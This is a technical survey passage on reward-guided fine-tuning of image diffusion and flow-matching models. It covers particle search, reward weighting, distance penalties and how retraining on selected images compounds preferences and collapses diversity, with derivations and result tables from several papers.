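The search needs a sampling method that injects new noise at each step, so that one partly denoised image can continue in several ways. Each step then works as follows:

1. Take the next denoising step M times from the current state, with different noise each time. The results are M candidates, or particles.
2. For each candidate, have the network estimate the noise, and use the estimate to predict the finished image: predicted image = (noisy image − b × estimated noise) ÷ a.
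3. Score each predicted image with the reward model.
4. Give each candidate the weight exp(predicted reward ÷ T), where T is again a temperature.
5. Pick one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and continue from there.

With four candidates and 50 steps, the search examines 200 candidates and returns one image.

Uehara and colleagues also describe a version that resamples across a whole batch of images, so a promising particle can replace weak ones elsewhere in the batch. This concentrates computation where it is most useful, but at low temperatures the whole batch can end up as copies of one image. When the goal is a high reward, they recommend selecting particles separately for each image, as DAV does.

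The search can find images that best-of-n rarely finds. Suppose a good image requires ten random steps during denoising to go well, each with a 50% chance. Only one ordinary image in 1,024 gets all ten. In a search with four candidates, at least one candidate gets a given step right 94% of the time, and this happens at all ten steps in 52% of runs. Each run needs about as many network evaluations as generating four ordinary images.

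The example assumes that the predicted rewards reveal every lucky turn immediately. In practice, particle search can lose its advantage over best-of-n. *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Denker, Padhy and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-6 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with FK-Steering, a particle search, using six particles. The mean ImageReward scores for three prompts were 1.334, 1.619 and 0.970 with best-of-6, and 1.207, 1.645 and 0.985 with FK-Steering.

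### Why early scores mislead

At high noise levels, the predicted image is roughly an average of many possible pictures. If a state could become a dog facing left or a dog facing right, the predicted image is a blur of the two. The reward model may give this blur a low score even if both finished pictures would score well, so the search can drop a promising candidate. Lee and colleagues list this error as one of DAV's two main limitations, along with the amount of computation the search requires.

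They reduce the influence of early predictions with a discount:

weight = exp(0.9^(steps left) × predicted reward ÷ T)

In the main image experiment, T was 0.005. If one candidate's predicted image scores 0.1 higher than another's, its weight is 1.12 times as large after the first of 50 steps, 4.2 times halfway through and about 485 million times at the end. The search therefore chooses almost at random early on and almost always picks the top-scoring candidate in the last steps. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 would increase the first-step ratio from 1.12 to about 5. Training with a discount factor of 0.95 led to reward over-optimisation.

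Lee and colleagues justify the discount by arguing that early steps have less effect on the final image, but Anil and colleagues' measurements suggest otherwise, at least for VQAScore. A better reason for the discount is that predictions of the final image are unreliable at early steps. DAV has to score those steps using blurry predictions, whereas P-GRAFT can concentrate on them because it scores them using the finished image.

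### The training loss

In each round, DAV searches for a batch of images, records every denoising state that led to each one, and trains the model on those paths. The updated model then runs the next search. The name refers to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and fitting a model to the estimates. Here the hidden quantity is the denoising path that leads to a high-reward image.

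The loss is

loss = average over searched paths of the sum over steps of [−log p(next state | current state)]

The probability of a single denoising step is easy to calculate because the model outputs a mean and adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size. So −log p is the squared distance between the next state and that mean, divided by twice the noise variance, plus a constant.

This loss depends on the sampling path itself, unlike the denoising loss that RAFT and GRAFT use. In ordinary sampling, the noise injected at each step averages to zero. In the searched paths, its average points towards higher reward, because the search kept the candidates whose noise raised the reward. The loss moves the model's mean in that direction, so the model depends less on lucky noise to reach the same reward later.

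Minimising this loss also minimises the forward KL divergence, which is the average, over searched paths, of

log(probability under the search ÷ probability under the model)

The model's settings affect only the second probability, so minimising the divergence means making the searched paths as likely as possible. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two probabilities and averages over the model's own paths instead.

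The direction of the KL divergence matters when the search finds several kinds of good image. Suppose half of the searched pictures show a street by day and half by night. A model that only draws day has an infinite forward divergence, because it gives night scenes no probability. Its reverse divergence is 0.69, since none of its samples are night scenes. A model that draws day, night and a murky mixture a third of the time each has a forward divergence of 0.41, but its reverse divergence is infinite because the search never produces the mixture. A model trained with forward KL therefore tends to cover every kind of image in the training data, though it sometimes draws poor images in between, while one trained with reverse KL may drop some kinds entirely.

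Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design*, prove that policy-gradient training with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence. DAV differs from reinforcement learning in this respect, but not from simpler loops such as RAFT and GRAFT, which also train by making selected samples more likely, though they use a bound on the likelihood. Covering everything the search finds also does not preserve variety if the search finds only one kind of picture.

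Repeated rounds can narrow the search in this way. Each one favours high rewards relative to the current model, so the preferences compound. Without the discount, k perfect rounds would give

new probability = original probability × exp(k × reward ÷ T) ÷ a constant

A hundred rounds would have the same effect as one round at a hundredth of the temperature, and unlimited rounds would end in collapse. A variant called DAV-KL resists this by adding a penalty to the loss:

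β × KL divergence of each denoising step from the original model

For Gaussian steps with equal noise, this is proportional to the squared distance between the new model's mean and the original's. In every round, it pulls the new model back towards the original.

### From 5.40 to 8.04 on animal prompts

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 by training a rank-4 LoRA on 40 simple animal prompts, with the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. They ran 100 rounds, each with a batch of 64 and a single training update, and repeated the experiment with three seeds. One run took about 14 hours on eight GPUs.

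Because the aesthetic predictor is differentiable, the search in this experiment used its gradient as well as its scores. The search shifted each candidate in the direction that would raise the predicted reward, then corrected the candidates' weights for the shift. The evaluation used 32 images per prompt, with ImageReward as a held-out measure and LPIPS, a perceptual distance between images, as the measure of diversity. The comparison also includes DAS, an earlier particle search that uses reward gradients and involves no training.

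| Model | Search when generating | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Original | DAS | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV | None | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV | DAV's search | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | None | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV-KL | DAV's search | 8.66 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

A share of the gain can be calculated from these figures:

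DAV: (8.04 − 5.40) ÷ (9.18 − 5.40) = 2.64 ÷ 3.78 = 70%

DAV-KL: (6.99 − 5.40) ÷ (8.66 − 5.40) = 1.59 ÷ 3.26 = 49%

These percentages are not comparable with the retained shares for GRAFT or DreamSync. Those are shares of the gain from searching with the original model, while these are shares of the combined gain from 100 rounds of training and a final search with the trained model. The 70% is the part of that combined gain that remains when a user switches the search off.

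Comparing DAV with first-round search requires the average score of DAV's own search on the original model, which Lee and colleagues do not report. The DAS score can be used instead, with some caution. DAV's gain is 145% of the DAS gain of 1.82 points, and DAV-KL's is 87%. Lee and colleagues ran DAS with 50 steps instead of its usual 100 to match the other methods, so DAS might score higher at its best settings, which would lower these percentages.

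Even so, DAV retained far more than the roughly one-fifth estimated for GRAFT. Its task was easier to learn because the aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so a single change of style can raise the score for all 40 animals. With VQAScore, each prompt needs a different improvement. DAV also had 100 rounds to accumulate the gain, compared with GRAFT's one. There was no test on unseen prompts, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to other subjects, such as a kitchen.

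After 100 rounds, searching with the trained model still added 1.14 points for DAV and 1.67 for DAV-KL.

### Did the pictures get better?

The average aesthetic score of 9.18 out of 10 for simple animal pictures is too high to take at face value. It probably reflects optimising for the predictor's score as much as the beauty of the pictures.

DAV scored 0.95 on ImageReward, close to the original 0.90, so the pictures did not lose what ImageReward measures. The increase is not a clear gain, because scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.21. DAV-KL raised ImageReward by 0.23 with a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.04, which makes it the better result if the goal is pictures that people like. There were no human ratings to test this.

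Diversity fell by 18% with DAV and by 11% with DAV-KL, but did not fall with DAS. One drawback of training the model on the search's images was therefore a narrower range of pictures, despite the forward KL loss.

DRaFT, which trains by passing reward gradients through the denoising steps, drifted much more. It reached the same aesthetic score as DAS, 7.22, in 1.7 hours of graphics-card time, but its ImageReward fell to 0.19 and its diversity to 0.46. DAV took 82.4 hours but reached a higher reward and a much better held-out score.

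The contribution of particle selection is hard to isolate. DAV-KL scored 7.11 with two particles and 6.99 with four, and Lee and colleagues found that the number of particles had little effect overall. If choosing between candidates had been the main source of the gain, doubling their number should have helped. The reward gradients probably produced much of the gain in this experiment.

Selection can work without reward gradients, however. Lee and colleagues also trained DAV-KL, with 16 particles per step, to make image files smaller or larger, and file size provides no usable gradient. Six rounds gave better rewards than 100 rounds of DDPO, in about half the computing time. When the reward favoured small files, the model removed the backgrounds and kept only the main parts of the animals.

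### Two ways to break the loop

Lee and colleagues removed parts of DAV to test whether it needs both repeated rounds and search. In one ablation, every search used the original model, so earlier rounds did not improve the training images. In the other, the current model generated images without any search, and training weighted them by the exponential of their reward. Neither version raised the aesthetic score.

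The first failure suggests that the search has to improve along with the model. The failure is also surprisingly complete, since GRAFT trained only on images from the original model and still gained several points of VQAScore. DAV's search added 1.14 points to a model that had already improved greatly, so it presumably raises the original model's scores too, and training on those better images should raise the average at least a little.

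One explanation is that DAV's settings suit frequent small steps. The discount keeps early selection weak, so a single search may bias the paths only slightly, and the gain may come from compounding that bias over many rounds. The missing average for the first search would help to test this. If it was barely above 5.40, the original model's search provided little improvement to train on, but if it was near 7, the problem was in the training settings.

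Reweighting failed in the ablation, but Black and colleagues raised the same kind of score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by repeatedly training on images weighted by score, without a search. The temperature may explain the difference. At a temperature of 0.005, an image that scores 0.05 below the best in its batch gets about 1/22,000 of the best image's weight. If the ablation kept this setting, nearly all the training would have come from one image per batch, and a higher temperature might have worked.

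The ablations therefore support repeating the search during DAV training, but they do not show how often it is needed. Searching every ten rounds might work as well with a tenth of the search compute. The ablations also do not compare particle search with repeated best-of-n at equal compute, or separate the effect of resampling from that of gradient guidance, since the reweighting run lacked both.

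### Resampling whole paths

Denker and colleagues use a simpler search and a more careful selection rule. Their method, iterative importance fine-tuning, lets the current model finish each image, then accepts or rejects the whole path at once:

acceptance probability = the smaller of 1 and [exp(reward ÷ T) × (path probability under original model ÷ path probability under current model) ÷ c]

The constant c sets the overall acceptance rate. The ratio of path probabilities corrects for earlier training. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to take a path, the ratio divides that path's score by three. Preferences from earlier rounds therefore do not compound as they do in plain DAV, and the target remains the original distribution weighted by exp(reward ÷ T). The sampling program can calculate the ratio as it runs. The method then trains on the accepted images with the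 ordinary denoising loss.

This allows a guarantee that the other loops lack. Denker and colleagues prove that the quantity

KL divergence from the original model − mean reward ÷ T

never rises from one round to the next, where the divergence covers whole paths. The proof assumes that each round of training finds the best possible model for its accepted images. A real network trained for a few steps won't do so exactly, but the quantity did fall steadily in a small experiment on sharpening photographs of flowers.

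They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward for one prompt at a time. In each of 25 rounds, they generated 128 images, accepted 10% of them, and trained for 40 steps on a buffer of recently accepted images. The table compares single images from the trained models with the best of six images from the original model. Diversity is one minus the cosine similarity of the images' CLIP vectors.

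| Prompt | Original reward | Best of 6 | After training | Retained share | Diversity before | Diversity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A green colored rabbit | −0.207 | 1.334 | 1.462 | 108% | 0.154 | 0.051 |
| Two roses in a vase | 1.130 | 1.619 | 1.534 | 83% | 0.108 | 0.077 |
| Two dogs in the park | 0.518 | 0.970 | 1.010 | 109% | 0.193 | 0.120 |

These shares are measured against a search on the original model, but that search is weaker than the one used in training. For normally distributed rewards, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.27 for the best of six. Measured against the top 10%, the shares would be roughly 60% to 80%. Training a separate addition for each prompt also makes retention much easier, because training on rabbits can't interfere with training on roses.

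Diversity for the rabbit prompt fell over the rounds to a third of its original value, despite the correction for earlier training and an additional KL penalty. Best-of-6 left diversity almost unchanged at 0.149. Denker and colleagues attribute the decline to LoRA. They also found that the usual guidance strength of 7.5 could produce oversaturated images after training, and that a different setting gave cleaner ones.

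The method can only accept images that the model already produces. Denker and colleagues note that it may struggle when high-reward samples are rare. A step-by-step search could help most in those cases.

### How often to update the teacher

Su and colleagues developed a method called VIDD for designing proteins, DNA and small molecules. It trains on individual denoising steps and does not make candidates compete. A teacher, which is an older copy of the model, takes one step from a partly denoised sample. VIDD weights that step by

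exp((predicted reward after the step − predicted reward before it) ÷ T)

and trains the current model to make it more likely in proportion to the weight. The partly denoised samples come from a mixture of the original model and the teacher. Including some from the original improved diversity in a protein-design test.

The teacher stays fixed for a set number of training steps before the current model replaces it. Su and colleagues varied this interval, which DAV's ablations don't cover. The table shows the predicted activity of DNA sequences and the combined reward for proteins designed to bind to PD-L1 and IFNAR2.

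| Steps between teacher updates | DNA activity | PD-L1 reward | IFNAR2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.06 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 8.28 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 7.76 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 7.71 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 7.23 | 0.91 | 0.12 |

Updating the teacher after every step was never the best choice, and on the DNA task doing so scored 0 on an independent test of biological validity, compared with 0.82 for updating every five steps. A teacher that changes constantly may pass on its errors before training can average them out. But the best interval was five steps for two tasks and 50 for the third, and performance varied erratically in between, so these results don't give image researchers a rule to follow.

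On biomolecular tasks, repeated training can also gain far more than the first search. The original DNA model had a median activity of 0.14, and best-of-32 raised it to 1.30. Single sequences from the trained model reached 8.28, a gain about seven times as large. For small molecules that bind to the protein Parp1, however, training achieved 73% of the best-of-32 gain.

Results like these can depend heavily on the implementation. When Lee and colleagues ran VIDD in their own DNA experiment, it reached an activity of 7.31, compared with 7.71 for DAV. The two published scores for VIDD differ by more than twice that 0.40 gap.

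## Online reward weighting on Stable Diffusion 3: convergence and collapse

*Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ORW-CFM-W2, which draws samples from the current model without DAV's search for better images before each round of training. It weights each sample by exp(reward ÷ T) and trains on them, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Fan, Shen and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3 and also worked out what would happen if the training loop ran forever.

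### From fixed data to fresh samples

In 2023, Lee and colleagues tried reward-weighted training with a fixed set of images and weights. The ideal result is therefore also fixed. It is the original distribution multiplied by the weights, and longer training only brings the model closer to it.

The online version generates a new batch from the current model before every update, so the target changes as the model improves. If the share of images showing a cat in the sky rises from 1% to 10%, each batch contains ten times as many of them to learn from.

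Weighting fresh samples without a search had failed in DAV's experiments, perhaps because of the very low temperature. Fan and colleagues weighted samples much more evenly on Stable Diffusion 3. With CLIP scores around 30 and a temperature of 10, an image that scores three points higher than another gets only 1.35 times the weight.

### Where repeated weighting ends

As with DAV without its discount, k perfectly learned rounds multiply each image's original probability by exp(k × reward ÷ T) and a constant. The constant is the same for every image, so it cancels when two images are compared:

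P(A) ÷ P(B) after k rounds = original ratio × exp(k × (reward of A − reward of B) ÷ T)

If A scores even slightly higher than B, this ratio grows without limit.

Suppose a model can make only three images for a prompt. Image A has a reward of 0.5, B has 0.7 and C has 0.9, and the temperature is 0.2. The last column gives the chance that two samples are different images.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Mean reward | Two samples differ |
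|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.59 | 52% |
| 1 | 31% | 50% | 19% | 0.68 | 62% |
| 2 | 10% | 44% | 46% | 0.77 | 59% |
| 3 | 2% | 25% | 73% | 0.84 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 11% | 88% | 0.88 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 5% | 95% | 0.89 | 9% |

Variety rises at first, because the original model mostly drew A, and then collapses. A diversity check after two rounds would not have revealed a problem. The reward levels off because the samples come to differ too little for selection to help much. Picking the best of eight samples would raise the original model's mean reward by 0.17, but would add only 0.01 after five rounds.

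The same happens if C is a bad picture that the reward model overrates.

Fan and colleagues prove a lemma that the model's distribution converges to the single image with the highest reward as the number of rounds grows. The lemma requires every weight to be positive and the model to learn each round perfectly. The proof also assumes that only one image has the highest reward.

If several images tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions. With a reward of 1 for a cat in the sky and 0 otherwise, perfect rounds would remove the failures and leave the successes as varied as before. Wang, Cheng and Ying (2026) state more generally, in *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, that in the limit the model concentrates on the highest-reward regions among the images it could originally produce.

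Perfect learning is the condition that real training is furthest from meeting. Fan and colleagues used batches of 64 images, so a rare high-scoring image may never appear in a batch, and the model can converge to lower-scoring images instead.

### A penalty on distance

The Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far one model's images would have to move to become another's. It is calculated by pairing each image from one model with an image from the other so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, then taking the square root of that average. KL divergence compares how often two models make the same image and ignores how similar different images are.

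Finding the best pairing is impractical for large image models, but flow matching provides a usable one. A flow-matching model turns noise into a picture by following a velocity, which the network estimates at each point along the way. Starting the original and fine-tuned models from the same noise gives a pair of pictures. This pairing can't be better than the best one, so its average distance is an upper limit. The two paths separate only because the velocities differ, and Fan and colleagues use this to prove that

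squared Wasserstein distance ≤ e^(2L) × average squared difference in velocity

L limits how sharply the original model's velocity can change between neighbouring noisy images. The training loss then includes

β × squared difference between the new and original velocities

This takes one extra pass through a frozen copy of the original network. An exact KL penalty would require the probability of each finished image, which takes a lot of computation for a flow-matching model.

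The bound can be very loose, since the factor e^(2L) is about 22,000 when L is 5. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) also objects that a squared-velocity penalty constrains the finished images only indirectly. Penalizing the distribution of images directly produced up to 29% more diversity at the same peak reward.

### How the penalty changes the limit

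Fan and colleagues derive a new formula, in which the exponent becomes k × reward ÷ T minus a penalty that adds up over the rounds. The derivation is heuristic and assumes that an image's probability falls exponentially with its training loss. If each image's penalty is the same in every round, the formula still predicts collapse to one image, the one with the best reward after the penalty.

The loss itself gives a more useful answer. Setting its derivative to zero shows that training can come to rest only when, for each noisy image,

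β × (current velocity − original velocity) = w × (reward-weighted velocity − current velocity)

Here w is the average weight of the pictures that the noisy image could have come from, and the reward-weighted velocity is what the model would learn from another round without the penalty. If all the pictures had become identical, that round would not change the model, and the right side would be zero. The penalty would then pull the model back towards the original. Training therefore cannot settle at complete collapse for any β above zero, although a small β still allows a large loss of variety.

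The same equation shows that the effect of β depends on the size of the rewards. Adding a positive constant to every reward makes no difference to plain exponential weighting, but here it makes every w larger and so weakens the penalty. On Stable Diffusion 3, Fan and colleagues set β to 1 and used raw CLIP scores with a temperature of 10, so a score of 35.5 gives a weight of about 35. If the program applied such weights without rescaling them, the penalty would be weak, and the model would stop changing only when another round would change its velocity by about 1/35 of its distance from the original. Subtracting 29 from every score would make the penalty 18 times as strong without changing the images' ranking.

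A distance penalty also favours a different kind of solution from a KL penalty. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) illustrates this with numbers clustered around −2 and 2 and a reward that is highest at 2. With a KL penalty, the cluster near −2 shrinks from half of the samples to about 11%. With a Wasserstein penalty, it keeps its half of the samples but moves to 0, closer to the reward's peak. In pictures, a cat on a roof might become a cat floating above that roof, instead of being replaced by another picture that already had a flying cat.

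In *WTF?!*, Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a penalty on velocity. The model that maximises reward minus this penalty sends each starting noise to the picture with the best balance between reward and the steering needed to reach it, so different seeds can still give different pictures. ORW-CFM-W2 uses weighted imitation, which does not exactly maximise this objective directly.

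### Limits of anchoring

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that reinforcement learning usually measures its KL penalty on the current model's samples, so once the model stops drawing night scenes, the penalty gives no signal to bring them back. ORW-CFM-W2 has a similar problem because it measures its penalty on noisy versions of current samples. The problem should be milder at high noise levels, where day and night scenes look nearly the same.

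Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by mixing in fresh samples from the original model, also weighted by reward. They prove that this mixture allows at most one stable end point, where the model can still make every image the original could. In the three-image example, if these samples make up 20% of every round's target, the proportions settle at 7% A, 15% B and 78% C. Mixing in real images can have a similar effect.

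### A cat in the sky

For the main test on Stable Diffusion 3, Fan and colleagues chose the prompt "a cat in the sky", which the original model handled poorly. They trained a LoRA adapter with CLIP score as the reward. They compared their method with RAFT and with ReFT, a reward-based method from protein research that they adapted so that the model trains on its own samples. They ran all three methods with and without the penalty.

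The table shows averages over 64 samples. Diversity is the mean distance between the images' CLIP vectors.

| Model | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 3 | 28.69 | 4.78 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 2.05 |
| RAFT with penalty | 30.88 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 3.26 |
| ReFT with penalty | 32.03 | 3.63 |
| Online weighting, no penalty | 33.63 | 3.47 |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | 35.46 | 4.21 |

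Online weighting reduced diversity by 27% without the penalty and by 12% with it. Fan and colleagues describe the images from all three unpenalised methods as nearly identical and take this as confirmation of their lemma.

The results only partly fit the lemma, which predicts a collapse onto the highest-reward image. RAFT lost the most diversity but gained only 0.6 points of reward, so its samples became alike while their reward was still low. This can happen when a model trains on the few highest-scoring samples from small batches and soon stops producing better ones.

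Premature collapse would also explain why the penalty raised the reward in all three comparisons. In theory, a penalty on distance should lower the reward somewhat, but here it may have kept the samples varied enough for selection to keep improving it.

These results still come from one prompt and have no error bars. CLIP supplied the training reward, the final score and the measure of diversity, so the table contains no held-out measure. Fan and colleagues also trained with three other reward models and show convincing pictures for prompts such as "a train on top of a surfboard", but they give no scores for them. They do not report the number of rounds on Stable Diffusion 3 or the mean reward of a best-of-n search, so the retained share is unknown.

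### A wider test with held-out scores

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) fill some of these gaps in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, a follow-up with the same first author. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 on prompts about colours, counting, positions, written words and artistic styles, again using CLIP score as the reward, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

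| Model | CLIP score | Diversity | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.27 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.97 | 20.81 |
| RAFT | 29.35 | 1.85 | 4.54 | 0.22 | 19.21 |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | 31.42 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 1.22 | 20.97 |

ORW-CFM-W2 raised the CLIP score by 2.2 points, well beyond the standard errors. Its gains on ImageReward and PickScore were too small to be sure of, and its aesthetic score fell. Diversity fell by 24%, twice the drop on the cat prompt, although the penalty was equally strong in both cases.

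RAFT did much worse here than in its developers' experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its CLIP score hardly changed, while every held-out score in the table fell.

Fan, Wei and colleagues blame the fixed penalty and propose one that varies by image, weaker for images that score above average and stronger for those below. Their method reached a CLIP score of 32.97 and a diversity of 5.13. It also pushes the model away from below-average images, so the varying penalty may not be the only cause of these results.

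### Changing the strength of the penalty

Fan, Shen and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3 only with penalty strengths of 0 and 1. They tried more values on small models.

One of these models drew handwritten digits, with a reward for even numbers. Without a penalty, its samples collapsed. Raising the penalty strength to 0.8 restored variety and reduced the reward only slightly. The model can produce varied samples and still score almost perfectly because many different drawings of a 2 or an 8 can reach the maximum reward of 1.

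Another model learned to draw small pictures that compress into small files. As the penalty for moving away from the original model rose from 0 to 1, the model stayed closer to the original and the final reward fell. A picture can nearly always be made a little plainer and its file a little smaller, so any limit on how far the model can move lowers the reward.

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which a strong fixed penalty protects diversity but slows learning, while a weak one risks collapse. The digit experiment suggests the trade-off is much milder when many different images can earn the full reward.

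### Why the reward stops rising

A reward curve can flatten because the samples have become alike, as in the three-image example, or because the penalty holds the model near its starting point. More rounds won't help in either case. A weaker penalty could help if the penalty is limiting the model, but it would make a collapse worse.

*MEND* (2026) uses two measurements that can distinguish these cases: the average distance between images for the same prompt, and the distance between the trained model's image and the original model's image from the same noise. Both use DreamSim, a network that estimates how similar two images look. The search gain provides a third check.

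| Measurement | Samples have become alike | Penalty holds the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between images for one prompt | Far below the original | Close to the original |
| Distance from the original's image, same noise | Usually large | Small |
| Search gain | Near zero | Often still large |
| Reward after weakening the penalty | Little change | Rises again |

A model can also show both patterns to some degree. If the reward is close to its maximum, the reward may level off for neither reason, as it did with the even digits.

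Entropy, a common measure of randomness, can stay constant while diversity collapses, as *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports for reinforcement learning. If a sampler adds the same amount of noise at every step, the entropy of each step is the same however alike the finished pictures are.

Diversity scores also don't show whether the pictures still match their prompts. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) treats the loss of recognisable content as a separate failure and checks for it with prompt-alignment scores.

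By these measures, RAFT's samples on Stable Diffusion 3 seem to have become alike, since their diversity fell by more than half while reward barely moved. High penalty strengths seem to have held the compression model back, since weaker penalties gave higher rewards. The case of ORW-CFM-W2 on Stable Diffusion 3 is less clear, but it seems closer to collapse than to being held back by the penalty. Fan, Wei and colleagues tracked it during training and found that training favored reward over diversity and ended with template-like images. One would expect this if a penalty strength of 1 was weak compared with the reward weights.

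## Retraining on curated images: whether selected flaws build up

Users of image generators also select training images, usually without knowing it. Midjourney, a commercial generator, makes four images for a prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects those enlarged images, so a model that trains on it learns from other people's favourites. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when each new model trains on images that users picked from the previous model's output. The analysis also applies when a reward model picks the images, and it helps to estimate how fast a favoured flaw can spread.

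### What repeated choices do

In their model, a user sees K images and picks each one with probability

exp(its reward) ÷ sum of exp(reward) over all K images

The reward represents the user's taste. The image with the highest reward is the most likely to be picked, but it isn't picked every time, as it would be in best-of-n. The next model learns the distribution of picked images perfectly, and the process repeats.

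Ferbach and colleagues prove that the mean of exp(reward) rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(reward) ÷ exp(highest reward)

Suppose users choose between two images, and exp(reward) is 1 for half of all images and 2 for the rest. By the formula, the mean must rise from 1.5 by at least 0.0625, and it actually rises by 0.083. The gain depends on how much the rewards vary. Since the mean can't rise forever, the variance must shrink to zero, and in the end only images with the highest reward remain.

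When K is very large, each round is equivalent to exponential weighting, so preferences compound as they do in online reward weighting. A reward error that does little harm in the first round can do much more in later rounds.

### How fast a favoured flaw spreads

The odds of a flaw are the number of images with it divided by the number without it. If selection multiplies the odds by s in every round and training is perfect, then

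odds after k rounds = original odds × s^k

If a flaw such as a sixth finger appeared in 1% of images (odds of 1 to 99) and selection doubled its odds each round, it would appear in 14% of images after four rounds (16 to 99) and 91% after ten (1,024 to 99).

If scores follow a normal distribution, a modest scoring error that raises the scores of images with a rare flaw by about 0.55 standard deviations doubles the flaw's odds in the first round of best-of-8. The same advantage has less effect in later rounds, because each one adds less selection pressure. Four perfect rounds would raise the flaw from 1% of images to about 6%, compared with 14% if its odds doubled every round.

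Incomplete learning slows the spread further. If each round multiplied the odds by 1.15 instead of 2, the flaw would reach only 3.9% after ten rounds. A loop that retains little of the gain from search should also be slow to pick up the scorer's mistakes, unless the mistakes are easier to learn than the improvements. A garish colour scheme, for example, works for any prompt, so it may well be easier to learn than correct counting.

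### Flaws the reward ignores

If images with and without a flaw have the same distribution of scores, selection doesn't change how common the flaw is. With perfect training, a flaw in 1% of images would then stay at 1% through every round. Real training can still make the flaw more common, for example because the network blurs fine detail or sees too few examples of a rare object.

The table compares the two routes. In the last two columns, training error puts the flaw into 1% of otherwise clean images each round. In the last column, selection also halves the flaw's odds.

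| Rounds | Reward favours flaw | Reward ignores flaw | Ignores it, training adds it | Penalises it, training adds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 1% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 14% | 1% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 56% | 1% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 1% | 10% | 2.0% |

Training error adds roughly the same amount of a flaw each round, but if the reward favours the flaw, selection also multiplies what is already there. A reward that penalises the flaw can hold it at a low level even though training keeps adding it.

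An experimenter can separate the effects of selection and training by measuring how often the flaw appears in all candidates, in the selected images and in new images from the trained model. A rise from the candidates to the selected images comes from selection, and a rise from the selected images to the new ones comes from training. A second run that trains on randomly chosen images would show how much the flaw grows without selection.

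Few flaws are completely unrelated to the reward. A scorer may not rate backgrounds directly, but if it gives higher scores to large, clear objects, images with empty backgrounds will be selected more often. Retraining on the selected images then makes empty backgrounds more common.

### How much reference data stops the growth

One remedy is to mix reference data, either real images or fresh samples from the original model, into every round. In the doubling example, suppose 1% of the reference images have the flaw. If reference images make up a fifth of the training set, the share of images with the flaw eventually settles at 61%. It settles at 7% if they make up half of the set, and at 1.9% if they make up two thirds.

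The result changes so sharply because doubling the flaw each round causes runaway growth only if more than half of the training data comes from the model's own selected images. Below half, the other data dilutes the flaw faster than selection multiplies it.

The same reasoning explains a general threshold for the reference share. When users choose one of K images, a round of selection can make an image at most K times as likely. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the reference share is above 1 − 1/K, the KL divergence from the reference data stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds follow. The threshold is 50% for a choice between two images, 75% for four and 87.5% for eight. They also prove that the mean of exp(reward) stays above that of the reference data, so some of the benefit of selection remains.

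These shares are enough but may be higher than necessary. Containing a flaw whose odds only double takes about 50% reference data, even if users choose among eight images.

Reference data also makes the outcome less sensitive to small scoring errors. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extended the analysis to users with different and inconsistent tastes. Without reference data, even a tiny scoring error in favour of one kind of image would eventually eliminate others that are just as good. They prove that if the share of reference data is above 1 − 1/K, training reaches the same end point from any start, and a small change in the reward has only a limited effect.

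Real images help with training error in a different way. Ferbach and colleagues show that retraining on a mixture of real and generated images, without any selection, converges to the best model the network can represent if the model starts close enough to that optimum and the network fits real images well enough given the share of generated data.

### From ten classes to one

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a flow-matching model that generates small images like those in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten equally common classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and simulated users picked 2,500 for training. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds.

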